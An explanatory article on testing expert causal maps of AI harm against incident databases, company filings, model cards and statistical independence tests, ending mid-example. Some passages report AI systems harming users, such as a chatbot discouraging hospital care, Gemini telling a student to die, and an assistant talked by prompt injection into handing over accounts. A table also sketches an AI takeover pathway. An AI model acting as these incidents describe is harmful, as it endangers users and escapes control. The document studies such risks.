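# Testing expert causal maps of AI harm against incident records, audits and deployment data

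## What a causal map claims and what the records contain

A causal map of AI harm is a diagram or ordered account of how an AI system could cause an injury, a fraud or a catastrophe. Researchers, AI companies and governments draw these maps to decide what to test before a release, where to put safeguards and what to write into law. Most of the maps began as expert judgment, because for years there was little other evidence. Now several organisations keep public databases of AI incidents, some laws require operators to report crashes, and AI companies keep logs of how people use their products. Whether a map fits these records depends on what its author claimed and on how the events came to be recorded.

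Take a short pathway. A company removes a safeguard from a chatbot, the chatbot gives a harmful answer, and a user who follows the answer suffers an injury:

safeguard removed → harmful answer given → user injured

Each of the three items is a node, and each arrow means that one node directly affects the next. The harmful answer is a mediator, a node through which an earlier node affects a later one. The map has no arrow running directly from the safeguard to the injury, and this is also a claim, that the safeguard affects the injury only through the answer.

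A real case shows what such a small diagram leaves out. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page summarises a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT discouraged a Florida pastor from going to hospital while his dizziness and pain grew worse. In July 2025 he reportedly entered hospital with a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries, in both lungs. The advice may well have delayed his treatment, as the suit alleges. But worsening symptoms can also lead a person both to question a chatbot and to need hospital care. Illness is therefore a confounder, a factor that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. It would make worried conversations and hospital admissions rise together even if no chatbot answer ever hurt anyone. The record also omits people who recover within a week of a chatbot wrongly reassuring them, because they don't sue. This is a selection effect,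 a distortion that arises because only some events are recorded.

### Five claims, and what would count against each

At its simplest, an arrow in the expert's pathway means that removing the safeguard makes harmful answers more likely. One chatbot that kept answering harmlessly after losing its safeguard does not refute this, because the claim is only about likelihood. A controlled comparison could refute it if two versions of a chatbot, identical except for the safeguard, were given the same questions and showed no difference in how often they answered harmfully. The comparison would need enough questions to detect an effect of the size the expert had in mind.

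When an expert draws no arrow from the safeguard to the injury, they are claiming that the safeguard has no direct effect on it. Once an investigator knows which answer a user received, learning whether the safeguard was on should then add no information about the injury. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and formal tests of a whole map rely on it. If, among users who received the same harmful answer, those without the safeguard were injured more often, the data would show that the map is wrong somewhere, but not where. The safeguard might also have displayed a line telling people to see a doctor, which protected them in another way, or a factor missing from the map might affect both the answers and the injuries.

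The order of the steps is easier to check. If timestamps show that the injury came before the answer, the pathway did not operate in that case. One such case is enough to refute a claim that the steps always come in this order.

A single case can also disprove a claim that the list of causes is complete. If a chatbot with every safeguard in place gives a stalker his victim's address, the map has missed a way that injury can happen. Loose collections of incidents are most useful for testing this kind of claim, because one well-documented case is enough and nobody needs to know how common such cases are.

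Claims about the strength of a causal link require the most data. Testing an expert's claim that removing the safeguard triples injuries requires the number of injuries per million conversations, both with the safeguard and without it. Calculating those rates requires the exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, measured here in conversations. Most incident records do not contain it.

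### The forms that maps take

The form of a map largely determines which of these claims its author makes. Drawing a flowchart means claiming some arrows and an order, and drawing a fault tree means claiming more. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the failures that could produce it. For example, an injury needs a harmful answer AND a user who acts on it, while a harmful answer needs a missing safeguard OR a user who persuades the chatbot to give one. An engineer who treats the branches as independent multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate, and uses 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) at an OR gate whose branches have probabilities p and q. The result is right only if the tree has every branch, so putting numbers on a fault tree almost amounts to claiming that it is complete.

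That may be too much to claim about catastrophes. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They suspected that fault trees, and event trees, which run forwards from an initial failure, were too simple on their own, since economic and political factors interact with the technical ones. They recommended some looser forms:

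- causal mapping, in which experts draw causes, consequences and the interactions between them;
- the fishbone diagram, which works back from a risk to its sources by asking "why?" again and again;
- the bow tie, which sets out the causes and consequences of a risk together with the controls meant to prevent it or limit the damage.

Looser maps take in more of the world. They also give the data less to contradict.

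A Bayesian network goes the other way. It attaches to each node a table of probabilities that depends only on the nodes with arrows into it. With S for the removed safeguard, A for the harmful answer and I for the injury, the example becomes

P(S, A, I) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(I | A).

If each node is yes or no, an unrestricted model of the three nodes needs seven numbers, and this map needs only five because it has no arrow from S to I. An author who fills in the probability tables also claims how strong each effect is, and data on rates can contradict those claims.

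The other extreme is a list of causes, the usual form in policy documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* gathers more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks and codes each by who or what causes it (a human or an AI system), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Such a list amounts to a claim that certain causes exist, and the before-or-after code is the closest it comes to ordering them. It has no arrows between the causes, so no pattern of dependence among them could contradict it.

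### Chin's six catastrophic pathways

Catastrophic AI risks have mostly lacked even a flowchart of how they would occur. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, criticized vague descriptions that omit the steps from present systems to disaster, and set out to supply those steps for six risks. The paper takes its terms from risk management standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is an occurrence or a change of circumstances, and a consequence is the outcome.

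| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with capabilities relevant to such weapons | Release of an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattack | A model with offensive cyber capabilities | A cyberattack | Compromised infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
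| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | A destabilised geopolitical environment | Any event could set it off | International conflict and war |

For each row, Chin draws an example scenario as a flowchart and asks where someone could intervene. For biological weapons, someone could intervene early, by limiting the capabilities of a design tool, or late, by reducing the severity of a pandemic. Nearly all measures against sudden loss of control have to come before anyone builds the system, whereas measures against gradual loss of control come mostly late because general capabilities are so desirable. Chin also sorts the risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether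 it comes from an AI's competence or its failure, whether one agent or several produce it, and whether the causes are linear or feed back on one another.

Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, and says that each pathway is one scenario among others that the paper does not cover. Taken literally, these statements mean that Chin makes no claim about how strong the causal links are or whether the flowchart is complete. A missing arrow does not imply that there is no causal link, and a cyberattack by a route missing from the flowchart would not refute it. Chin claims only that the links shown could operate in the order shown. That claim is hard to refute, because even many years without such an incident would not show that one is impossible.

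Even so, some rows are easier to test than others. Employment statistics can provide evidence on whether AI is displacing human labour. A geopolitical pathway that any event could set off rules out almost nothing. The environmental pathway has no single triggering event, as Chin notes, so a database of discrete incidents is the wrong place to look for it.

Chin offers precedents instead of records, including the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the 1973 coup in Chile. These are good evidence that the later steps of a pathway can happen. They provide no evidence about the first arrow, from a modern AI model to the attack or the seizure of power, because no such model was involved. The 2010 Flash Crash is a partial exception because trading algorithms helped drive the market down, though they were nothing like AIs with general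 capabilities.

### The public incident databases

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects published reports of harm and near harm from newspapers, courts, police and other public sources. Its incident numbers had reached at least 1783 by late November 2026. The total number of incidents is slightly lower than the highest incident number because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

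The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged, because the editors do not adjudicate every claim. They exclude an event if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Someone has therefore judged that a causal arrow runs from the AI system to the harm before an event enters the database, so counting entries cannot confirm that arrow.

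The rule on near harm matters just as much for testing safeguards. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event qualifies. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because the built-in safeguard contained the danger. This rule makes sense for a catalogue of failures, but a test of whether safeguards prevent injuries has to compare their successes with their failures, and the rule leaves out the successes. The guide also excludes by default model errors that stay inside testing, demonstrations of a security flaw that nobody has exploited, and aggregate claims that cannot be broken down into identifiable events.

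Each incident record has one principal date. When editors cannot establish when the harm occurred, they use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, the date of the article. Testing a claim about the order of steps requires a date for every step, which a researcher would have to find in the underlying reports.

Which incidents get recorded also depends on who is looking. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *About* page credited one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. The database gained 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and at least thirteen of the titles name Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted a search back through the local press, and warns against reading such clusters as measures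 of how often harm occurs. Incidents also vary in how many people they affect. One of the 148 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers a Florida couple whom scammers tried to cheat with an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, collects its records automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to actual harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents,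 hazards and unrelated events. In early November 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,857 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the highest incident number in the AI Incident Database. Part of that gap comes from hazards, such as a forecast of how much water German data centres will use. Some of it may be double counting, because an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be recorded as a separate event.

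Some classification errors directly affect causal claims. In December 2025 an automatic system landed a plane safely after an emergency. The OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) shows that the classifier labelled one report of the landing an AI incident because the system had prevented harm. Counting that entry as a failure would give the causal arrow from the system to harm the wrong sign.

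A third collection is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC defines an incident as something sudden and disruptive, such as a loss or an emergency, that "becomes public" and either does harm or could do so. This definition excludes slow harms and unpublicised ones.

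One event shows how much the definitions differ. In November 2026 the OECD monitor listed a case in Singapore in which a driverless shuttle nearly hit a schoolgirl before a safety operator intervened. Nobody was hurt, so the event was a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the classifier labelled it an incident. It would qualify under AIAAIC's definition, which includes potential harm. Whether it counts as a near harm in the AI Incident Database depends on whether the operator was part of the AI system. The database requires the intervention to come from outside the system, but its guide's definition of a system can include human operators.

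### Reports, audits, logs and investigations

Public databases mostly hold accounts that someone else chose to publish. Mandatory reporting involves fewer intermediaries, because the operator has to write the account. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) argued that a mandatory repository under federal oversight would allow first-hand, validated reports. But operators only have to report events that cross the legal threshold, and many near misses do not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) drew on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and covered near-miss reporting and voluntary channels as well as mandatory thresholds. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted equivalent of the near-miss systems in mature high-risk industries.

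Developers hold far more records than the public databases do. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The comparison is rough, since an incident in a company's queue may not have hurt anyone, but it suggests that little of what developers see reaches the public. Developers also decide most of what outsiders can see. Their usage logs include uneventful conversations, which are needed to measure exposure and so to test a claim about the strength of a causal link. But the logs end when the user closes the window, so the company usually doesn't know whether the person followed the advice or fell ill anyway. Automated monitors also miss incidents within the company's own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors,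 reported 38.3% of the incidents.

In an audit, an outside researcher, a regulator or a hired firm feeds a system controlled inputs and compares the outputs. Because the auditor sets the inputs, confounders cannot distort the comparison, so an audit is strong evidence about the arrow from input to output. It does not measure what people then do with the output. A randomised trial applies the same logic to users by randomly assigning them to a system, but no ethics board would approve a trial with serious injury as the outcome studied.

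Investigations give the most detailed account of a single case. Investigators with access to logs, staff and design documents can reconstruct the order of events and find causes that no expert had listed. If the logs were not preserved, they have to guess. They also choose which cases to investigate, generally the worst ones, so even a large number of excellent investigations would not cover ordinary operation.

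### Why failures are not a sample of uses

Suppose people hold a million conversations with a chatbot, 900,000 with a safeguard on and 100,000 with it off. Removing the safeguard triples the risk of injury, from one in 10,000 conversations to three in 10,000. There would then be 90 injuries with the safeguard on and 30 with it off. A database that captured every injury would show the safeguard off in only a quarter of its entries, and a careless reader might conclude that the safeguard causes harm.

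Now suppose journalists decide which injuries reach the database. A missing safeguard makes a better story, so they cover one in three of the injuries that happened without the safeguard and one in thirty of the rest. The database receives ten cases with the safeguard off and three with it on. The share without a safeguard rises from 25% to 77%, though nothing about the chatbot or its users has changed.

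Knowing the exposure corrects the first error but not the second. Dividing the recorded cases by the number of conversations gives a rate of one in 10,000 without the safeguard and one in 300,000 with it, a thirtyfold difference when the true difference is threefold. A larger database would not help either. Ten times as many conversations, with the same journalists, would yield about 130 entries and the same wrong answer, which would look more precise.

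Selection can also create an association between unrelated causes. For example, harm might occur only when a safeguard fails or a user intends damage, with the two unrelated across all conversations. In a database that records only harmful conversations, every case without a failed safeguard must then have a malicious user. Each cause will therefore be less common where the other is present, and an analyst who drew an arrow between them would be mistaking an effect of the database's inclusion rule for a causal link.

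## Comparing the risks named in documents with the incidents on record

The simplest way to check a causal map against incident records is to see whether the harms that experts, developers and companies write about appear in the records, and whether anyone had written about the harms that did occur. If no document names a recorded harm, that is an omission in the documents, however the harm reached the database. A feared harm may be missing from the databases because it is rare, slow to develop or not newsworthy.

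### How a text becomes a map

Most documents about AI risk are written as prose, so coders have to turn them into causal maps. The coders, who may be people or language models, identify pairs of causes and effects, merge different wordings of the same factor and mark where they disagree.

Take a warning to investors in Microsoft's annual report of August 2018, which Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Whose Risks Count?* After listing flawed algorithms, biased datasets and inappropriate data practices, Microsoft wrote that "these deficiencies could undermine the decisions, predictions, or analysis AI applications produce". The sentence then ends with the words "subjecting us to" legal liability, among other harms. One coder could read this as a chain:

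deficient data → bad predictions → legal liability

Another could attach "subjecting us" to the deficiencies themselves:

deficient data → bad predictions
deficient data → legal liability

The grammar allows both readings. On the first, deficient data lead to lawsuits only through bad predictions. On the second, someone could sue Microsoft over how it collected the data even if every prediction was right. Court records could refute a map based on the first reading without refuting one based on the second, so a test of Microsoft's claim would partly test the coder's interpretation of it.

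Coders also differ in how far they depart from the original words. Causal Map, which publishes coding methods for evaluators, gives the example "I was eating less and felt quite lethargic". Most schools of causal mapping would code this as an arrow from amount eaten to energy level, and would code a remark about eating properly and feeling lively in much the same way. Causal Map's method deliberately leaves out the strength of an effect and whether it is positive or negative. This avoids attributing claims to speakers that they didn't make, but claims about strength can't be tested later if they were never coded.

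*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects the risks that developers describe on model cards, the documentation for AI models hosted on Hugging Face. A language model extracted 3,588 distinct risks from the cards with original risk text. The researchers then removed near-duplicates by hand, which also takes judgment, leaving 2,863. One entry, "outputs realistic faces", is a node without an arrow on a causal map because it doesn't specify a consequence. Realistic faces could lead to fraud, defamation or no harm.

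To measure disagreement, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is far more common than the others. Suppose two coders each label 98 of 100 incidents as arising after deployment and two as arising before it, but choose different pairs. They agree on 96 incidents, but on none of those that either coder labeled as arising before deployment. Chance alone would produce about 96% agreement (0.98² + 0.02²), so kappa is roughly zero.

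### AI incidents and company filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to check whether companies had named a type of harm before their AI systems were involved in it.

The researchers started with 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident one of the 24 risk types in the MIT repository and identified the companies that had provided or deployed the system. The researchers then collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and the model labelled the passages about AI with the same risk types. They compared each incident with the filings in force when it began and with the company's next filing. Both were available for 1,901 incidents.

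| Category | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident, so the incident counts as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet named no matching risk in either filing, so that incident counts as missed.

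The labels look reliable, since the model agreed with a human coder at a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 filing passages. The matches between incidents and filing passages are looser. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, the matching passage described the harm in 89, but almost half of the matches rested on general sentences such as "AI algorithms may be flawed."

Companies had disclosed, before or after the event, the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Part of this gap could be due to chance, because a company that lists many risks will match many incidents. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues ran 1,000 shuffles of the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. In the shuffled data, companies would have disclosed the risk types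 of 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms in advance, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. Chance therefore does not explain why companies so rarely disclosed social harms, but listing common risks would account for most of their apparent foresight about system failures.

The share of incidents the companies missed also depends on how broad the categories are. When the repository's seven broad domains replace its 24 types, the share missed falls from 50% to 42% for all incidents and from 98% to 58% for social harms. Under the broad domains, for example, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers counts as a warning about damage to public debate. If any mention of any AI harm counts, companies missed 26% of incidents. At every level, they missed a larger share of social harms than of system failures, so that finding depends less on the choice of categories than the 50% figure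 does.

The 1,901 matched incidents are also unrepresentative of the full set of 9,001. Malicious use makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, often because no company is named in the records. OpenAI is absent because it was not registered with the Commission, although Alphabet was the only registered company with more incidents than OpenAI.

Companies mostly did not learn from their own incidents. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of risk, only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose harms in their filings when somebody can make them pay for those harms. The pattern fits this explanation, except that companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, which the researchers had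 expected to count as a financial risk. They suggest that this is because platforms are legally protected from liability for other people's content. That may be right, but they had no data on what any incident cost, so the causal link from cost to disclosure remains untested. A missed incident also does not show that a company broke the law, since the incident may not have mattered to investors.

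### What developers and researchers write about

Rao and colleagues made a similar comparison using model cards, which are not written for investors. They compared the risks on the cards with 967 risks from the MIT repository, which come mostly from researchers, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
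|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

They conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. That is fair for developers on malicious use, but harder to defend for researchers, because the database counts events while the repository counts entries in other people's frameworks. A researcher who lists fraud once and economic harms five times is not predicting that fraud will be rare. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that fraud and scams appear in 40% of the documents reviewed. The developers' column also includes duplicates, and 96% of the risk sections on model cards were exact copies of others, so the column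 partly measures which text people copy.

The gap between 18% and 4% for socioeconomic and environmental harm also doesn't show that researchers worry too much about these harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over years are unlikely to appear in them.

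Li and colleagues read 499 incidents involving generative AI. Two of them trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement to reach consensus. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, more than any other failure. Some of the harms are partly guesses, because the coders assumed the worst when a report left it unclear whether anyone had been hurt. For example, the coders treated a case in which a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down as though the advice had been wrong.

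### What the incident tracker's labels support

In the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues use a causal taxonomy to code each risk by entity (who or what causes it), intent (whether it is intentional) and timing (when it arises). A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Each label has an "other" option for unclear cases. A single reviewer coded each risk as its original authors had presented it.

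The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to apply the same labels to the AI Incident Database. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described an early version, in which the model summarised the reports and assigned the labels in one step and rated the severity of the harm in another. This version also stored a short justification for each decision so that a person could trace mistakes. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight models classified ten incidents, too few to support firm conclusions. All the models exceeded the human baseline on the causal labels. On severity, the experts agreed with each other only modestly, at 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses.

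According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, about half of the recorded incidents are intentional and only 2% are pre-deployment. In the documents that Slattery and colleagues coded, the figures were 34% and 13%. The AI Incident Database by default excludes errors that stay inside testing, so pre-deployment incidents are unlikely to be recorded. The gap between 2% and 13% is therefore weak evidence that experts worry too much about what happens before deployment.

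The timing label also describes when a risk occurs, which can be long after its cause. A hiring system trained on biased data in March may not reject an applicant because of that bias until October. Li and colleagues looked instead at where failures arose. They traced 112 of their 499 incidents at least partly to design, which includes collecting training data, and 118 to development and evaluation. The tracker's 2% therefore does not rule out a map in which most harm begins with the training data.

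The figure for intent supports a little more, since it rules out any map in which AI does harm only by accident. But the intent may be a person's, and the largest group of incidents involves systems for making deepfake videos, so the figure does not mean that AI systems intended half the harm. It also does not show that half of all AI harm is deliberate. The mix of incidents changes quickly. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository tracker, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025.

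The mix of incidents also depends on the database. In that version, fraud and scams made up about 27% of incidents, and few were cyberattacks. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws 54,386 incidents from English and Chinese news archives and existing databases. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm accounted for 18% of these, and fraud for 12%. An expert who had ranked cyberattacks near the top of a list would therefore seem to have predicted well if checked against RiskNet, but to have exaggerated the risk if checked against the other database.

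### Shares and counts

The MIT AI Risk Repository also reports that the share of incidents due to weak capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. It is easy to read this as evidence that AI systems became more reliable. Consider some invented numbers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capability | 50 | 50 |
| Deepfakes | 20 | 120 |
| Everything else | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |
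| Share due to weak capability | 50% | 25% |

The share of system failures has halved only because people reported 100 more deepfakes. The number of failures hasn't changed. Even if it had risen to 60, the share would still have dropped to 29%.

Some causes may well have made up a smaller share of reported incidents even as their counts rose. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, a cause's count falls only if its share drops by more than a third in a year. Counts also depend on whether editors treat a recurring failure as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Neither shares nor counts show whether systems fail more often per use or people are using more of them.

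### Matching nodes, guessing at arrows

All these comparisons match nodes. They check whether a harm named in a document also appears in the records, but not what caused it. In January 2026 Meta warned investors about vulnerabilities in its AI, including prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tricks a model into doing something it should not. That April, hackers began talking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues count the incident as covered. But Meta's warning also mentioned the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a theft of weights would have matched just as well. Testing an arrow from the assistant to stolen accounts would require comparing how often attackers succeeded with and without the assistant.

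The people who write incident records usually don't know the causal links that a map's arrows represent. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an AI incident. When they and other experts annotated 41 incidents, they marked 51% of their annotations as "potential". Where reports lacked technical detail, annotators were told to infer likely causes from earlier incidents involving similar systems. This is sensible for a single incident, but it makes it circular to use the whole collection as evidence about causes. If annotators blamed one mistranslation on biased data, they are more likely to blame the next one on it too, and the database will then contain a pattern that the annotators created.

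Reporters are also often guessing at the cause, or repeating a guess by a lawyer or company spokesman. A language model that reads the article can then record that guess as the cause. In *RiskNet*, Zhang and colleagues used a model to extract a cause from each news report, and treated similarity between causes as one of the signals that two reports described the same event. Two reports that blame the same crash on different causes are therefore less likely to be grouped as one incident. Researchers would most want to see this disagreement, but they may miss it if the reports are listed as separate incidents.

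The model that labelled the *RiskNet* incidents got the timing right in 94% of test cases, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.34. This can happen when a model handles the common label well and the rare ones badly.

Models also fill gaps with plausible details. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model read news about 286 incidents and picked out which of 171 work tasks had involved AI. It agreed substantially with human annotators (kappa 0.76), but its main error was naming plausible-sounding tasks from the wrong sector. An invented cause would be harder to catch than a wrong task, because the article may not state the actual cause.

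Better source texts make the causes of incidents easier to identify. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with 6,639 incidents. Of these, 6,297 were documented in security advisories and patch notes by engineers, who generally know what a flaw was once they have fixed it. The other 342 came from AIAAIC's news summaries, and the researchers warn that their labels for these are weaker. Some causes leave no public trace. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a company whose instructions to human raters bias the feedback used to train its model, which an outsider could discover only from the company's own records.

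This simple check can expose an omission even though it doesn't establish any cause. It works only if coders can leave an incident unmatched, because forcing every incident into the nearest category hides the gaps the check is meant to find. Li and colleagues allowed themselves to add categories, and found a harm missing from the earlier literature they had reviewed: several magazines had received so many poor AI-generated submissions that their editors closed their online submission portals.

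## Testing a whole diagram statistically

Matching the harms in documents with the harms in records does not test the arrows of a causal map. With data on every node, a statistician can test a whole map by checking the conditional independences that its missing arrows imply. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues designed such a test for maps that experts draw, in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023). They tried it on protein signals in human cells, the fuel consumption of cars and response times in a cloud application. None of these involves AI harm, but the calculation is the same for any causal map.

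### From missing arrows to independences

Take the chatbot pathway again, with two more steps:

safeguard removed → harmful answer → advice followed → injury → lawsuit

The parents of a node are the nodes with arrows directly into it, and its descendants are all the nodes downstream of it. Under a rule called the local Markov condition, each node is independent of everything except its descendants once its parents are known. Applied to the chain, the rule gives:

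- whether the user follows the advice is independent of the safeguard, given the answer;
- injury is independent of the safeguard and the answer, given whether the user followed the advice;
- a lawsuit is independent of the safeguard, the answer and the advice, given the injury.

That makes six independences, one for each of the six pairs of nodes with no arrow between them.

To test one of the independences a map implies, an investigator holds the parent constant and checks whether an association remains. Suppose 20,000 users followed harmful advice, half with the safeguard on and half with it off. If the map is right, the two halves should have about the same number of injuries. With 50 injuries in one half and 58 in the other, the p-value is about 0.44, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur about 44% of the time even if the safeguard made no difference. With 50 and 90, the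 p-value is below 0.001, which is under the usual threshold of 5%, so the investigator rejects the independence. The investigator must then repeat the comparison among users who did not follow the advice, because the independence should hold there too.

This gets harder as the number of parents grows. Six yes-or-no parents split the cases into 64 groups, many of them nearly empty, and with continuous measurements no two cases match exactly. The investigator then needs a statistical model to make up for the lack of matching cases, and that model can be wrong. Eulig and colleagues point out that no general-purpose test keeps its false-alarm rate at the chosen 5% for every kind of data.

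### Why a count of violations means little

A violation is an independence that the map implies but a statistical test rejects. Counting violations isn't enough to decide whether to reject a map, because nobody knows what the threshold should be.

Even a perfect map will fail some tests. If it implies 100 independences and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, about five will fail by chance. But in simulations with 400 observations, Eulig and colleagues found that the true map failed up to 20% of its tests in some settings, even after the standard corrections for running many tests.

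A bad map can also have few violations. If there is too little data, the tests will miss real associations. And every arrow an expert adds removes an implied independence, so a map with arrows everywhere leaves few independences to test. Three violations could therefore be a good result for a map with few arrows but a bad one for a map with many.

### Shuffling the labels

Eulig and colleagues get around this by comparing the expert's map with scrambled versions of itself. They count the violations of the expert's map, then keep every arrow in place and reassign the labels at random. One shuffle of the chain might give:

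lawsuit → safeguard removed → injury → harmful answer → advice followed

They count this map's violations in the same data and repeat the procedure with many more shuffles. Larger maps have too many possible labellings to try them all. There are almost 40 million ways to label 11 nodes, so on the real data they drew 1,000 at random.

A shuffled map implies as many independences as the original, and testing them requires holding the same numbers of factors constant, so false alarms should affect both about equally. If the expert knows anything about the system, the original should have fewer violations than nearly all the shuffled maps.

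The result is a pair of p-values:

p_LMC = the share of shuffled maps with no more violations than the expert's map

p_TPa = the share of shuffled maps that imply exactly the same independences as the expert's map

A low p_LMC supports the expert's map because it is evidence against the hypothesis that the expert's labels are no better than random ones. This is the reverse of how most people read p-values. p_TPa, which requires no data, measures whether the map is distinctive enough for the test to be meaningful.

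| p_TPa | p_LMC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Any value | This test cannot refute the map |
| 5% or less | Above 5% | The map is falsified |
| 5% or less | 5% or less | The map survives, but is not proved |

In the middle row, "falsified" means only that the map did not do clearly better than chance. A correct map can also fail this test when there are too few data. In simulations by Eulig and colleagues, true maps passed at the 5% level on average, except for ten-node maps tested on ten observations. Many pathways to AI harm have about ten well-documented cases, so a failure on such a small sample would be weak evidence that the expert was wrong.

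### Chains too short to refute

Maps that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and no test of independences can tell them apart. For example, the chain A → B → C and its reverse, C → B → A, both imply only that A and C are independent given B. So of the six ways to label a three-node chain, at least two, counting the expert's own, will score as well as the expert's, whatever the data.

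| Nodes in the chain | Possible labellings | Labellings implying the same independences | p_TPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |

At the 5% level, the permutation test can refute a straight chain only if it has at least five nodes, however much data there is. The check on p_TPa also keeps the rule from wrongly falsifying short chains. For a three-node chain, p_LMC is never below 33%, so without the check the rule would falsify every such chain, including the true ones.

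The shape of a map matters as well as its size. Consider this one:

safeguard removed → harmful answer ← malicious user → earlier account bans

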